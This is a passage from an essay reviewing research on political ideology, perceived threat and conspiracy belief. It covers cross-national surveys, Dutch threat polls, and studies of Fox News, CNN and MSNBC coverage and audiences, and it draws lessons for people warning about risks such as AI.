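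A picture of a spider is also a poor substitute for a spoken warning. Poppelaars and colleagues, in *Reflecting on Existential Threats Elicits Self-Reported Negative Affect but No Physiological Arousal*, asked people to think about threats that psychologists call "existential", such as death or isolation. Participants reported considerably worse moods but showed no significant change in physiological arousal. If thinking about their own death does not make people sweat, skin conductance is unlikely to show how they react to an argument about human extinction.

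### War, money and the police in 56 countries

Surveys can ask about dangers that people live with. Brandt, Turner-Zwinkels and colleagues (2020), in *The Association Between Threat and Politics Depends on the Type of Threat*, used World Values Survey answers from 60,378 people in 56 countries, collected between 2010 and 2014. With an average of 1,078 respondents per country, they had 80% power to detect a correlation of .09 in a typical country. They looked beyond the United States because about three quarters of the data in an earlier meta-analysis of threat and politics came from there.

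The researchers grouped the survey's questions into six types of threat and compared each with five political views. Two were economic (accepting inequality and wanting less government ownership of business) and two were cultural (disapproving of homosexuality and abortion, and wanting scarce jobs to go to men and natives first). The fifth was where people placed themselves between left and right.

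| Threat | Went with more right-wing answers on | Went with more left-wing answers on |
|---|---|---|
| Violence: war, civil war, terrorism | Homosexuality and abortion; jobs; self-placement | Government ownership |
| Crime in the neighbourhood | None | Inequality; self-placement |
| Police interference and racism | None | Homosexuality and abortion; jobs |
| Losing a job, or failing to educate one's children | None | Inequality; homosexuality and abortion |
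| Going without food, medicine or cash | Homosexuality and abortion; jobs | Inequality; government ownership |
| Government surveillance | Government ownership | None |

Of the 30 possible links between threats and political views, six were with right-wing views, nine were with left-wing views and 15 were not significant. Economic threats tended to go with left-wing economic views, and threats of violence with right-wing cultural ones. Brandt and colleagues think people favour the politics that seem likely to deal with the danger they have in mind. Someone afraid of losing her job has an obvious reason to want unemployment benefits, and someone afraid of terrorists may want a stronger state and tighter borders.

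Crime fits this explanation badly. People who felt unsafe in their own neighbourhoods were no more culturally conservative than others, and placed themselves slightly further left. This also fits poorly with Crawford's proposal that physical threats in particular matter more to social conservatives, since burglary and assault are clearly physical threats. Perhaps neighbourhood crime is mainly an indicator of poverty.

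Averages across 56 countries also hide large differences between them. In the United States, the people most worried about violence placed themselves further right than the least worried, by 13% of the left–right scale. In Kazakhstan, they placed themselves further left, by 10% of the scale. Brandt and colleagues tested whether 26 features of countries, from corruption to climate, helped explain such differences, and few did.

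The stereotype could have arisen from the kinds of threat researchers asked about. Americans who placed themselves further to the right tended to worry more about violence, but those further to the left tended to worry slightly more about each of the other five threats. A researcher who had asked Americans only about war and terrorism would have concluded that people who feel threatened are conservative, and much of the older research did concentrate on such dangers. Brandt and colleagues also describe a survey that asked a representative sample of Americans about 73 fears. People on the right were more afraid of gun control, illegal immigration and government corruption, and people on the left were more afraid of climate change, pollution and overpopulation.

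Two other studies suggest that the pattern extends beyond one questionnaire. Lukaszewicz surveyed 1,013 people in 2018, and according to Dong and colleagues, liberals reported more threat overall. Economic conservatives were less fearful than others, while social conservatives, especially those who stressed security, felt more threatened by other people. Dolan describes an experiment with two games, in which conservatives played more cautiously when the theme was survival and liberals did so when they stood to lose money.

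### Threats that move people left

A survey taken at one time cannot show whether fear changes people's politics or their politics shapes what they fear. In three experiments described by both Brandt's and Dong's teams, Eadeh and Chang tested whether a threat could push people to the left. They presented Americans with threats such as losing access to health care, pollution and corporate misconduct. Support for left-wing policy rose in the area under threat. For instance, people who read about threats to health care became more supportive of liberal health policies.

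The change was limited to the subject of the threat, and nobody showed that reading about pollution changes a person's party allegiance. But the experiments contradict the idea that fear always helps the right. The threat of corporate misconduct is especially relevant to AI, because many warnings about AI describe companies taking risks with other people's lives. Economic fear, however, can move people to the right. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, Americans who read about the economic threat from COVID-19 became more hostile to foreigners and, indirectly, somewhat more conservative.

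Anspach's distinction between fear of other people and fear of authority may help explain why results conflict. In his survey, fear of others was associated with conservative opinions about as strongly as fear of authority was with libertarian ones (standardised coefficients of .17 and −.14), so combining the two fears into one measure would have partly cancelled out these associations. Strong Republicans feared other people more than strong Democrats did, but feared authority less. He collected the answers in 2017, during Donald Trump's first year as president, and suggests that this may be why Democrats feared authority more. The gap could well have reversed under a Democratic president.

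The idea deserves stronger evidence. Anspach measured fear of authority with a single question about avoiding dealings with people in authority, which does not distinguish fear of a boss from fear of the federal government. He also tested 89 people in a laboratory, using some of the same data as Bakker and colleagues. Skin reactions alone did not predict their opinions. Among those who saw outsiders as the greater danger, stronger reactions went with more support for deportation and surveillance, though not for the death penalty. Among those who saw government as the greater danger, reactions made no difference, although Anspach had expected them to increase opposition. He sorted people into these groups by asking about immigration, surveillance and the death penalty, the same subjects he then compared their opinions on.

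### Feeling threatened, worrying, and thinking an issue important

Researchers often treat "threatened", "worried" and "important" as interchangeable. Bomm, Bergmann and Bakker tested this in *Threat and Worry (Often) Go Together; Salience Stands Apart* (2026), using a survey of 1,863 Dutch people from late 2022. Respondents used a seven-point scale to rate twelve issues on how important the problem was for the Netherlands, how worried they were about its consequences for them personally, and how threatened they felt by it.

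People rated every issue higher for importance than for worry, and higher for worry than for threat. The housing shortage scored 5.79 for importance, 3.89 for worry and 3.13 for threat, presumably because many people who already own homes think that others ought to have them. Worry and threat had an average correlation of .70. Importance correlated less strongly with both (.58 with worry and .47 with threat).

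Which side felt more threatened depended on the issue. People on the right felt more threatened by crime, energy costs, inflation, the labour shortage and the arrival of asylum seekers. People on the left felt more threatened by climate change, COVID-19, nitrogen pollution, political polarisation and the inhumane reception of asylum seekers. The two sides differed little on the housing shortage and the war in Ukraine. For the war, the correlation between feeling threatened and right-wing ideology had a magnitude of .001, which seems at odds with the claim that conservatives respond especially strongly to physical danger.

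Whether people were asked about threat, worry or importance almost never changed which side appeared more concerned. The exception, in one of 36 tests, was the labour shortage. People on the right felt more threatened by it but rated it slightly less important, and the correlation with importance was not significant. The size of the gap changed much more. Ignoring direction, the average correlation with ideology was .14 for threat, .16 for worry and .23 for importance. Polls about how important a danger is will therefore tend to show a wider gap between left and right than polls about how worried people are.

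The two questions about asylum seekers concern the same people arriving in the same country. The right felt much more threatened when the question mentioned their "influx" (a correlation of .41), and the left felt much more threatened when it mentioned their inhumane reception. An advocate writing a warning could accidentally produce a similar reversal through their choice of words.

The respondents were all Dutch, and the survey always asked about importance first and threat last, so earlier answers may have influenced later ones. Bomm and colleagues did not preregister their analysis. Still, the twelve issues give a much broader picture than three unpleasant photographs.

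### What is left of the stereotype about worry

Conservatives do not worry more than liberals about danger in general. The physiological evidence that they do has mostly failed to replicate, the best test of self-reported feelings found no such pattern, and surveys covering a wide range of threats find many that worry the left more. The opposite stereotype, that liberals worry and conservatives don't, is no more accurate, because Americans who worry about war and terrorism lean right, as do Dutch people who feel threatened by crime.

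The evidence does support a narrower claim, that the left and right tend to worry about different things. In the United States, people on the right more often worry about political violence and immigration, while people on the left more often worry about the environment. This tendency is modest, has many exceptions, and describes averages in particular countries at particular times.

This research gives an advocate some guidance about climate change, which worries the left more in both the American and the Dutch data. For nuclear war, it offers a weak reason to expect more concern on the American right. It offers almost no guidance about AI, which people could see as a weapon, a threat to their jobs or a case of corporate misconduct.

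None of these studies included a question about human extinction. The closest question in the World Values Survey was about "a war involving my country", and the Dutch survey's question on climate change was about worry over the consequences for the respondent's own life.

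## Surveys of conspiracy belief and the charge of paranoia

### Hofstadter's essay

The other stereotype, that conservatives see plots everywhere, owes much to the historian Richard Hofstadter. His essay *The Paranoid Style in American Politics* (1964) described a way of arguing full of "heated exaggeration, suspiciousness, and conspiratorial fantasy". *Harper's Magazine* published it in the month that Barry Goldwater, the candidate of the Republican right, lost the presidential election. Its recent examples came mostly from the right. Senator Joseph McCarthy had blamed America's setbacks after the Second World War on an immense conspiracy of high government officials, and Robert Welch, who led the John Birch Society, had called President Eisenhower a conscious agent of the Communists.

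Hofstadter's "The Paranoid Style in American Politics" makes a more qualified claim than its reputation suggests. He wrote that he was borrowing a clinical word without diagnosing anyone, and that the style mattered because more or less normal people used it. He also wrote that it was not necessarily right-wing, and found it in the popular left-wing press, among some opponents of slavery, and among the Populists, who in 1895 accused the "gold gamblers" of Europe and America of a thirty-year plot. He conjectured that a modest minority of people may always be inclined to think this way, and that the tendency grows stronger when they find themselves shut out of political bargaining.

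Malik (2024), in *On the legacy of the paranoid style in American politics*, argues that Hofstadter was often wrong about both the paranoid style and populism, and that his errors shaped much of the later debate. Hofstadter also chose his episodes to illustrate a style, so we can't use them to estimate how many conservatives or liberals thought this way in 1964 or think this way now.

### Twenty American surveys

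A team of political scientists has since compared the two sides using 20 surveys of a total of 37,776 Americans between 2012 and 2021, and data from 26,416 people in 20 other countries.

Eight of the American surveys, from October 2016 to May 2021, covered 52 conspiracy theories. Republicans and conservatives were more likely to believe that Barack Obama had faked his birth certificate and that global warming is a hoax. Democrats and liberals were more likely to believe that Donald Trump was a Russian asset and that the Koch brothers, two billionaire donors to conservative causes, controlled the world. Many theories appealed equally to both sides, including those about the murder of President Kennedy, fluoride in drinking water, genetically modified food and the origin of AIDS. A theory invented by researchers, that the government requires compact fluorescent light bulbs because they make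 people easier to control, also appealed equally to both sides.

Conspiracy theories that are much more popular on one side mostly accuse people on the other side or are backed by the believers' own leaders. This pattern would be expected if people follow party cues or protect their own group when they judge evidence. It is therefore weak evidence about whether one side has a more suspicious temperament.

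The results from abroad are similar. In the summer of 2020, pollsters asked people in the 20 other countries about 11 conspiracy theories, and none was consistently more popular on the left or on the right. The belief that global warming is a hoax, which is more common on the right in America, was more common on the left in Egypt, Mexico, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Across all theories and countries, the average correlation between belief and right-wing ideology was 0.03.

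Because a sceptic could object to any choice of conspiracy theories, the team wrote five accusations that would fit either party and varied only which party was accused. One was that the party's leaders were secretly plotting with large banks to lie about the health of the economy. Half the respondents, chosen at random, read the version about Democrats, and the rest read the version about Republicans. The team ran this experiment with 2,041 people in 2017 and 3,994 in 2020, which gave ten comparisons. People on both sides believed an accusation more readily when it was about their opponents. Republicans and Democrats were equally biased in five of the comparisons, and Democrats were more biased in the other five. When the team sorted people by ideology instead, liberals were more biased than conservatives in six comparisons, and the other four showed no difference.

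Democrats were surveyed in 2017 and 2020, when Trump was president and their party had lost the White House, so these results don't establish that Democrats are the paranoid party.

The team also measured general conspiratorial thinking. In 18 surveys, 31,741 people said how far they agreed with four statements, such as that the people who really run the country are unknown to the voters. The average correlation was .04 with conservative ideology and .03 with Republican identity. In the eight surveys where the team could measure ideology by people's views on policy, the average was .09.

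Only 2016 stands out, when Trump was campaigning with frequent talk of conspiracies. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average Republican score rose from 3.13 in October 2012 to 3.51 in October 2016, then fell to 3.17 by October 2018. Democrats averaged 3.19, 3.19 and 3.17 in the same months. The team concluded that left and right do not differ systematically, though they noted that their data covered only three presidencies.

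Other traits predict conspiracy belief somewhat better than politics does. Enders, Klofstad and colleagues (2024), in *The sociodemographic correlates of conspiracism*, asked 2,021 Americans about 39 theories in 2021. Belief had an average correlation of −.16 with age and −.10 with both education and income. An advocate looking for a suspicious audience would be more likely to find one among young people with low incomes than among Republicans, though all of these links are too weak to predict much about an individual.

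### Four studies that found more conspiratorial thinking on the right

Some researchers think the two sides differ. In *The Paranoid Style in American Politics Revisited*, van der Linden, Panagopoulos and colleagues (2020) concluded from four American studies with 5,049 participants that Hofstadter's picture of the right still holds. The psychologist John Jost, who helped develop the theory of motivated social cognition, was a co-author. The team found a correlation of .27 between conservatism and conspiratorial thinking. Very conservative people scored about three quarters of a standard deviation above very liberal people (Hedges' g = .77). If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen very conservative person would outscore a randomly chosen very liberal person about seven times in ten. The team found little or no sign that conspiratorial thinking rises at both extremes.

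Part of the disagreement comes from the questions.

| Sample | Questions about conspiratorial thinking | Correlation with conservatism |
|---|---|---|
| The 18 pooled surveys, 2012–2021 (31,741 people) | Four general statements | .04 on average |
| van der Linden and colleagues, national sample, February 2018 (1,000 people) | Five general statements | .19 |
| The same researchers, online workers (430 people) | The same five statements | .18 |
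| The same researchers, national sample, August–September 2016 (1,500 people) | One general question and two about the 2016 election | .28 |
| The same researchers, convenience sample (2,119 people) | The same three questions | .26 |

The election questions were whether the 2016 presidential election would be rigged and whether vested interests behind one side controlled the media coverage. Trump was telling his supporters much the same thing that summer, so a Republican could have agreed out of loyalty to Trump without being generally suspicious. In the two samples that answered only general statements, the correlation was about .18, which accounts for 3% of the variation in people's scores, compared with 7% for a correlation of .27. The largest sample was also far from typical of the country, since 59% were 65 or older and only 22% were women.

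The surveys also differed in how they measured paranoia. The sample of online workers answered a proper paranoia scale, with items such as "I often feel that strangers are looking at me critically", and their scores had a correlation of only .11 with conservatism. The correlations were higher in the two largest samples, at .25 and .30, but there the researchers measured paranoia by asking whether society was becoming more lawless and whether life was safer than in the past. People can believe, rightly or wrongly, that crime is rising without thinking that anyone is plotting against them.

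These objections do not discredit the 2018 national sample, which answered neutral questions. On a scale from 0 to 100, very conservative people averaged 75 and very liberal people 65. The gap is real, but both groups leaned towards believing in hidden plots. In the pooled surveys, the two parties were level in October of the same year on different general statements, so the year alone does not explain the discrepancy. Perhaps the five statements put to the national sample in February suited conservatives slightly better. Even the largest plausible difference between the sides is modest, and a very liberal audience would also include many people who suspect hidden plots.

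### Both extremes, in 26 countries

Neither study describes what happens in most of Europe. *Conspiracy Mentality and Political Orientation across 26 countries*, by Imhoff, Zimmer and colleagues, combined two sets of surveys with 104,253 respondents, none of them in the United States. Participants rated general statements about secret organisations and hidden causes, placed themselves on a left-right scale, and named the party they supported.

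Conspiratorial thinking was higher at both ends of the political scale than in the middle. In the first set of surveys, which used a nine-point scale, it fell by 0.40 points for each step away from the far left, was lowest a little left of centre, and then rose by 0.17 points for each step towards the far right. The second set, from 13 European countries, also showed a U shape. The right tended to score higher overall in the first set (B = 0.115), but this linear trend was not statistically significant in the second (B = 0.068).

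The difference was clearer when the researchers classified people by the parties they supported. Supporters of traditional, nationalist and authoritarian parties scored higher than supporters of green and socially liberal ones, while a party's position on economics made no reliable difference. This matters for the stereotype because a conservative who mainly wants lower taxes and fewer regulations is a different listener from a nationalist who thinks foreigners are taking over his country.

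The country also makes a large difference. The right scored higher in Austria, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden, and the left scored higher in Spain. In Hungary the right scored higher in July 2017, but the left did by the spring of 2018, around an election that the governing right won. In Romania the left scored higher in early 2018, when the governing left claimed to be fighting a "deep state" run by the financier George Soros, but the right did by June 2019. The samples in the two sets differed, so some of these reversals may have nothing to do with politics, and Imhoff and colleagues call their explanations speculative. Still, if conspiracy belief came from a temperament peculiar to conservatives, the higher-scoring side should not change within a year.

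In both sets, people whose party was outside the government scored higher, and this predicted scores better than their position between left and right. The difference appeared almost entirely on the right, however, where supporters of far-right parties were much more conspiratorial when their party was in opposition. *Conspiracy mentality around the globe tends to be particularly pronounced* (2022), from Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz, cautions that the cause is uncertain, because people who already believe in plots may be drawn to parties that seldom win.

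### What happens when a side loses

Surveys that question the same people before and after an election are a better test of whether losing makes them more suspicious. Miller, Farhart and Saunders (2026), in *Losers’ Conspiracy*, surveyed five nationally representative samples of Americans this way around the elections of 2016, 2018 and 2020. According to University of Delaware's *Losers’ Conspiracy* (2025), in four of the five samples the losers became more conspiratorial after the result, while the winners stayed the same or became slightly less so. The researchers suggest that blaming hidden manipulation protects people's self-esteem by sparing them from accepting that voters rejected their side.

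PsyPost's *Trump voters' conspiracy beliefs about the Democratic Party increased* describes a smaller study by Haiyan Wang and Jan-Willem van Prooijen around the 2020 election. Trump voters came to believe more conspiracy theories about the Democrats after his defeat, while Biden voters came to believe fewer about the Republicans. The researchers detected no change in general conspiratorial thinking, but their sample was small and unrepresentative, so they could have missed one.

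If losing an election is what makes people suspicious, Trump's victory in November 2024 should have made Democrats more so, and it apparently did. *Trajectories of Psychological Outcomes During the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* (Stavrova, Ren and colleagues, 2026) surveyed American voters, half Democrats and half Republicans, seven times from three weeks before the election to sixteen weeks after it. The main analysis included the 623 people who answered often enough. *Trump's 2024 victory flipped the psychological differences between liberals and conservatives* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that conspiratorial thinking rose among Democrats as the result became known and tended to fall among Republicans. Most of the changes among Democrats lasted for the four months of the study.

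The flip described in the headline is clearest for trust in institutions. Republicans trusted institutions less than Democrats did before the election and more afterwards, and the gap kept widening. Conspiratorial thinking rose among Democrats, but this does not establish that they overtook Republicans. The study covers a single election and ended a month after the inauguration, so it did not measure how the parties compare in 2026.

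Democrats were more suspicious in general, but they did not embrace the most obvious theory, that Trump had stolen the election. AlterNet's *'Didn’t play the same'*, relaying a *New York Times* report, cites a survey in which 89% of respondents accepted his victory as legitimate, compared with 65% for Joe Biden's in November 2020. Leaders had behaved very differently after the two elections. According to States United's *Tracking Attitudes About Voters’ Confidence in Elections*, officials who had spent years alleging fraud made almost no such claims after the 2024 vote. Losing may make people more likely to suspect a plot, but which plot they believe in seems to depend a good deal on whom they listen to.

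Democrats' confidence in vote counts did not last. Ahead of the 2026 midterms, 64% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans trusted the coming count, according to Declare News, a little-known news site. A Republican audience in 2021 and a Democratic audience in 2025 shared some of the same doubts about elections.

### Conspiracy theories and risk arguments

A warning of extinction can sound like a conspiracy theory even when it accuses nobody. Hofstadter wrote that the paranoid speaker "traffics in the birth and death of whole worlds", believes that time is running out and sometimes names the year. Hofstadter's speaker also collects evidence obsessively (McCarthy's 96-page pamphlet on McCarthyism had 313 footnotes) and gives special weight to people who have left the enemy's side. A warning that AI could end humanity within a decade has all these features if it comes with a long bibliography and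 quotes former employees of AI companies, so a listener who judged it by style alone might dismiss it.

Unlike a conspiracy theory, a risk argument does not require anyone to intend harm. Enders and colleagues define a conspiracy theory as an idea in which a small group of powerful people work in secret, for their own benefit and against the common good. They add that experts have not shown the idea to be likely. Hofstadter similarly observed that the paranoid mind sees decisive events as the results of someone's will. By contrast, a faulty radar could lead a frightened general to start a nuclear war that nobody wanted. The climate warms because billions of people heat their homes and drive to work. Several AI companies could each release a system before testing it properly because each feared that the others would do so first.

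One way to tell a conspiracy theory from a warning about existential risk is to suppose that everyone involved is honest and means well. Welch's theory about Eisenhower fails under that assumption because it was an accusation of disloyalty. The risks from faulty radar and from companies with reason to hurry remain.

Some warnings combine an argument about risk with an allegation of a secret plan. "AI companies may lose control of their systems" is a risk argument, while "AI companies know that their systems will kill us and are hiding it" alleges a secret plan. The allegation might be true, as the one about Watergate was, but it needs evidence about what particular people knew and did. It would also give a suspicious listener a reason to believe in the danger that has nothing to do with how AI works. Engineered pandemics are a harder case, since a terrorist could release a virus on purpose.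 But the warning still does not depend on a secret plot by the powerful, because the same virus could escape from a laboratory by accident.

The general statements in these surveys don't mention human extinction, so they can't show directly how conspiratorial people respond to warnings about it. The closest evidence concerns climate change. van der Linden and colleagues asked their two largest samples whether climate scientists and their political allies were deliberately misleading the public, and whether selfish interests were scheming to make global warming look like a major threat. Conspiratorial thinking correlated with agreement at .49 and .51, so people who suspect plots in general often suspect those who warn about the climate too.

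It would be easy to conclude that this explains why conservatives distrust climate scientists. The published correlations allow a rough check. In the 2016 national sample, conservatism had a correlation of .59 with belief in the climate plot and .28 with conspiratorial thinking. When ideology is held constant, the standardised coefficient for conspiratorial thinking is

β = (.49 − .28 × .59) / (1 − .28²) ≈ .35

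Conspiratorial thinking could then account for about .10 (.28 × .35) of the .59 political gap. The result is almost the same in the largest sample, .10 of .58. Most of the gap must have some other source, such as party cues or dislike of the proposed remedies. Even .10 is probably too high, because two of the three questions measuring conspiratorial thinking were about the 2016 election.

Conspiratorial people are more likely to think that those who warn about the climate are lying, which suggests they might also treat a warning about AI as a plot. But conservatives are at most modestly more conspiratorial than liberals, and the difference can change with election results. Advocates should expect this reaction in audiences of either party, and should not assume that a Republican's scepticism comes from conspiratorial thinking.

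The climate questions also covered only one kind of plot, in which the people giving the warning exaggerate the danger, and not the possibility that oil companies had hidden it. A conspiratorial person might well have agreed with both claims, since the pooled surveys found that people who score high on conspiratorial thinking tend to believe theories that favour the left as well as the right. With AI, the same person could believe that companies exaggerate the danger to win rules that shut out smaller rivals, or that they conceal it to keep selling their products. A useful survey would cover both theories and include a separate question on whether the respondent thinks AI could kill everyone.

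## What studies of Fox News, CNN and MSNBC show about their audiences

People who call conservatives fearful or paranoid are often thinking of Fox News viewers. They might mean that the channel broadcasts frightening stories, that frightened people choose to watch it, or that watching it makes people frightened. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a channel could broadcast alarming stories to people who were calm before watching and are just as calm afterward.

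### Fear in pandemic headlines

Ray Charles Howard, a marketing professor at UVA's Darden business school, and his colleagues collected 997,902 headlines that foxnews.com and cnn.com published between January 2020 and January 2022. According to the school, they sorted the headlines into seven topics, separated hard news from opinion, and used software to compare how much fear-based language the two sites used.

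Fox's headlines contained more fear than CNN's on average, but not in coverage of the virus. CNN's pandemic headlines contained much more fear than its other headlines and more than Fox's pandemic headlines, while Fox's contained no more than its ordinary news. Once vaccines arrived, Fox used more fear than CNN in headlines about vaccine side effects and mandates, and about as much in headlines about side effects as in those about the disease itself. Fox's overall average was higher because it ran frightening headlines more often, not because individual headlines were unusually frightening. UVA Darden gives the direction of these differences but not their size, so it is hard to judge how much a reader would have noticed.

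Fox viewers complied less with public health measures and had lower vaccination rates. Howard suggests that people avoid whatever they have learned to fear, so CNN's audience avoided the virus and Fox's avoided the vaccine. Fox's audience would have seemed complacent or fearful depending on whether an observer saw only its response to the virus or only its response to the vaccine.

Howard calls the study descriptive because it did not connect the headlines to anyone's behaviour. People who already distrusted the vaccine may have looked for headlines that agreed with them. The headlines also came from websites, which viewers of the evening programmes may seldom visit.

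### Anxious words on Fox News and MSNBC

Transcripts are closer to what viewers hear. In *Changing Channels?*, Lanning, Wetherell and colleagues analysed 12,427 transcripts, about 69 million words, of weekday programmes shown between 4 p.m. and midnight in the election years 2012, 2016 and 2020. They used software to calculate the share of words that belonged to each of several dozen lists, including one for anxiety and one for risk. The scores below are in standard deviations, where zero is the average evening across both channels and all three years.

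| Words about | Channel | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | Fox News | −0.13 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Anxiety | MSNBC | −0.56 | −0.24 | 0.27 |
| Risk | Fox News | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| Risk | MSNBC | −0.34 | −0.64 | 0.54 |

Fox viewers heard more anxious language than MSNBC viewers in 2012 and 2016. By 2020, the two channels used anxious language at the same rate, and MSNBC used more risk-related language than Fox. MSNBC's use of positive words fell by about one standard deviation between 2016 and 2020, a much larger drop than Fox's.

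A channel's coverage may become more anxious when the other party holds the presidency, much as voters seem to become more suspicious of plots after their side loses. Barack Obama was president in 2012 and 2016, and Donald Trump in 2020. But 2020 was also the year of the pandemic, which MSNBC covered at greater length than Fox and with more attention to public health. Three years are too few to separate these explanations.

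Lanning and colleagues expected competition for viewers to push the channels further apart, but found no sign that it had. Across 23 measures of language, the average gap between the channels was 0.60 standard deviations in 2012, 0.57 in 2016 and 0.42 in 2020. A computer model could still identify the channel from a transcript 80% of the time, relying mostly on style. Speakers on Fox said "you" more often, while those on MSNBC used more nouns and more formal, analytical language.

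The two channels differed less in their moral vocabulary. In 2020 they were level on talk of purity, Fox talked slightly more about authority, and MSNBC talked slightly more about loyalty, where its lead had been wider in 2012. Moral foundations theory predicts more talk of all three on Fox. An advocate who used the language of loyalty only on Fox would misjudge what both audiences are used to hearing.

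Word counts are a crude measure. A host who tells viewers not to worry adds to the anxiety score just like one who tells them to worry, and transcripts leave out tone of voice, pictures and music. The figures are good evidence against the idea that Fox's coverage is always the more anxious, but they don't measure how anxious its viewers feel.

### Climate change on cable

Lauren Feldman and three colleagues studied how the channels covered climate change, using 269 hours of prime-time programmes from 2007 and 2008 that discussed it in some substance. Two graduate students classified each hour as "dismissive" if at least 80% of the views and information in it challenged the reality or severity of climate change, its human causes or the need to act, and "accepting" if at least 80% conveyed that the problem was real and required significant action.

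Big Think's *Study Maps the Relationship Between Cable News and Climate Change Perceptions* reports that Fox News broadcast 182 of the 269 hours of climate coverage, CNN 66 and MSNBC 21. Nearly 60% of the Fox hours were dismissive, while more than 70% of the hours on each of the other two channels were accepting. But 20% of Fox's climate hours accepted mainstream science and another 20% were mixed or neutral, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Climate Patterns*. Fox's accepting coverage therefore came to about 36 hours, more than all of MSNBC's climate coverage.

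So in those years Fox viewers probably heard more about climate change than other viewers did, but mostly from people who thought the danger was exaggerated. A later check by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, ranked the networks similarly. It judged 72% of Fox's climate segments in 2013 misleading, compared with 30% of CNN's and 8% of MSNBC's, according to Mother Jones' *New Study* (2014). One inaccurate statement was enough for a segment to count as misleading, so the figure does not mean that 72% of Fox's climate coverage was false.

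Fox's tone therefore varied with the danger, and neither fearfulness nor complacency alone would have predicted how it covered the climate, the virus and the vaccines.

### Choosing a channel and learning from it

Feldman's team also surveyed 2,164 American adults in late 2008. People who watched more Fox News were more doubtful about global warming, and people who watched more CNN or MSNBC were more convinced and concerned, even after the researchers controlled for party, values and other media use. The link was stronger among Republicans than among Democrats, whose views varied little with the channel they watched. Republicans who watched CNN and MSNBC generally accepted that the planet was warming and that this was a threat.

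These viewers chose their own channels. Selective exposure, the tendency to seek out sources that agree with what you already think, can link a channel to worry even if watching it has no effect. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 Republicans worry about AI, and that Fox News is watched by 200 of the worried and 300 of the unworried. Then 40% of Fox viewers are worried, compared with 60% of the others. Someone who saw only those percentages might conclude that Fox reduces worry about AI, even though television changed nobody's mind in this example. Age could produce the same pattern if older people both watched more Fox and worried less about AI.

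Researchers can adjust for differences between audiences, such as age and party, only if they have measured them. Feldman's team acknowledged that Republicans who often watch CNN or MSNBC may be less conservative than those who often watch Fox, which could explain part of the result. Surveys that question the same people more than once handle this problem somewhat better. Hmielowski, Myers and colleagues used one in *An attack on science?* and concluded that conservative media lowered people's trust in scientists, which made them less certain that the planet was warming. But people who are losing trust in scientists for some other reason might start watching more Fox as a result.

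Partisan channels also have more politically mixed audiences than the phrase "Fox viewer" implies. *Selective exposure and echo chambers in partisan television consumption* (Broockman and Kalla, 2025) argues that people can form a habit of watching a channel whose politics they only partly share, because they like something else about it. According to PoliSciData, a website that summarises political science research, about two thirds of the people who watch partisan channels support the matching party, and many of those supporters are only weakly attached to it. In a Pew survey cited by Lanning and colleagues, 93% of the people who named Fox as their main news source were Republicans or leaned that way. The two figures are compatible, since many people watch a channel that isn't their main news source.

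Most Republicans don't watch much Fox News. Lempinen (2023), describing an earlier version of the Broockman and Kalla study, reports that one in five registered Republicans watched at least eight hours of it a month, or about two hours a week, and that 15% of Democrats watched about as much CNN and MSNBC.

Researchers try to separate the effect of watching from the choice to watch by finding something that changes how much people watch but is unrelated to their opinions. Martin and Yurukoglu (2014), in *Bias in Cable News*, used the number that a local cable company gives a channel. People flipping through channels reach 30 before 60, so Fox gets more viewers in towns where it has a low number. The numbers are unrelated to the residents' characteristics that predict viewing and voting, so they work rather like a lottery that assigns some towns more Fox than others.

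In *How media incentives stoked the culture war*, Grossmann (2025) interviewed the economists Aakaash Rao and Shakked Noy, who applied this method to Gallup's question about the country's most important problem. Where cable news had more viewers because of its channel numbers, more people named issues such as crime and immigration, and fewer named economic ones. Rao and Noy estimate that cable news accounts for about a third of the rise since 1996 in the importance of cultural issues relative to economic ones.

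That effect is on salience, which can change without any change in worry. But it applies to CNN and MSNBC as well as Fox, and Rao and Noy trace it to a commercial motive that all three share. Their minute-by-minute viewing records show that when a news programme turns from culture to economics, more people switch to entertainment or turn off the television. If segments about human extinction lost viewers in the same way, all three channels would have a reason to avoid them, whatever their politics.

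### Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN

Political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla ran the most direct test of how watching these channels affects people. They used data from internet-connected televisions to find homes that watched a lot of Fox News and hardly any CNN or MSNBC, then wrote to the residents and invited them to take paid surveys. Lempinen (2022), in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*, reports that 763 people agreed to watch a different channel if asked. They watched about 14 hours of Fox a week, and 92% called themselves Republicans, according to CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022).

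The researchers chose about 40% of the group at random and offered them $15 an hour to watch CNN in the evenings from 31 August to 25 September 2020. They made no such offer to the rest. The researchers told Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, that people had to pass quizzes about what CNN had shown to get paid, and that they answered an average of 12.4 out of 15 questions correctly. They watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week.

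During that month CNN concentrated on the severity of the pandemic and Trump's handling of it, while Fox concentrated on race and protests and largely played down the virus. Three days after the payments stopped, the people who had watched CNN rated COVID-19 as more important than the harm done by racial protests. They were less likely to believe that Trump's campaign was taking serious precautions at its rallies or that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent postal ballots. They also rated Trump about 3 points lower on a "feeling thermometer", which measures how warmly people feel towards someone.

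The experiment had no detectable effect on how the viewers voted in November. They came to trust Fox less but did not come to trust CNN more. Two months later, nearly all of them had gone back to their old viewing habits, and their opinions had gone back too.

This is hard to reconcile with any theory that explains an audience's response to danger by its temperament. The two groups had heard different things about the virus, but they probably differed little in temperament, because they were assigned at random and a month of television is unlikely to have changed how easily these people take fright. Those who watched CNN accepted a good deal of what it told them, although many had disliked it for years and the theory of identity-protective reasoning would predict that they would pick its reports apart. They also became less inclined to believe in a plot to steal the election, which suggests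 that some of what looks like a paranoid disposition is ordinary trust in a familiar source.

The experiment included only people willing to watch CNN for money, and the viewers most hostile to CNN had probably declined. It also tested only Fox viewers. Broockman and Kalla said they would have paid CNN viewers to watch Fox if a Democrat had been president, because they wanted to know whether a channel hides the failings of its own side's president. They found that CNN was selective too, and gave much less coverage than Fox to Trump's success in getting Israel and two Arab states to normalise relations. It is not known whether CNN's regular viewers would have learned as much from a month of Fox.

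Attitudes to climate change hardly moved, but viewers could only learn about what CNN was covering, and that month it focused on the pandemic and the election. The result therefore need not mean that conservatives resist the subject of climate change.

### How long a single story lasts

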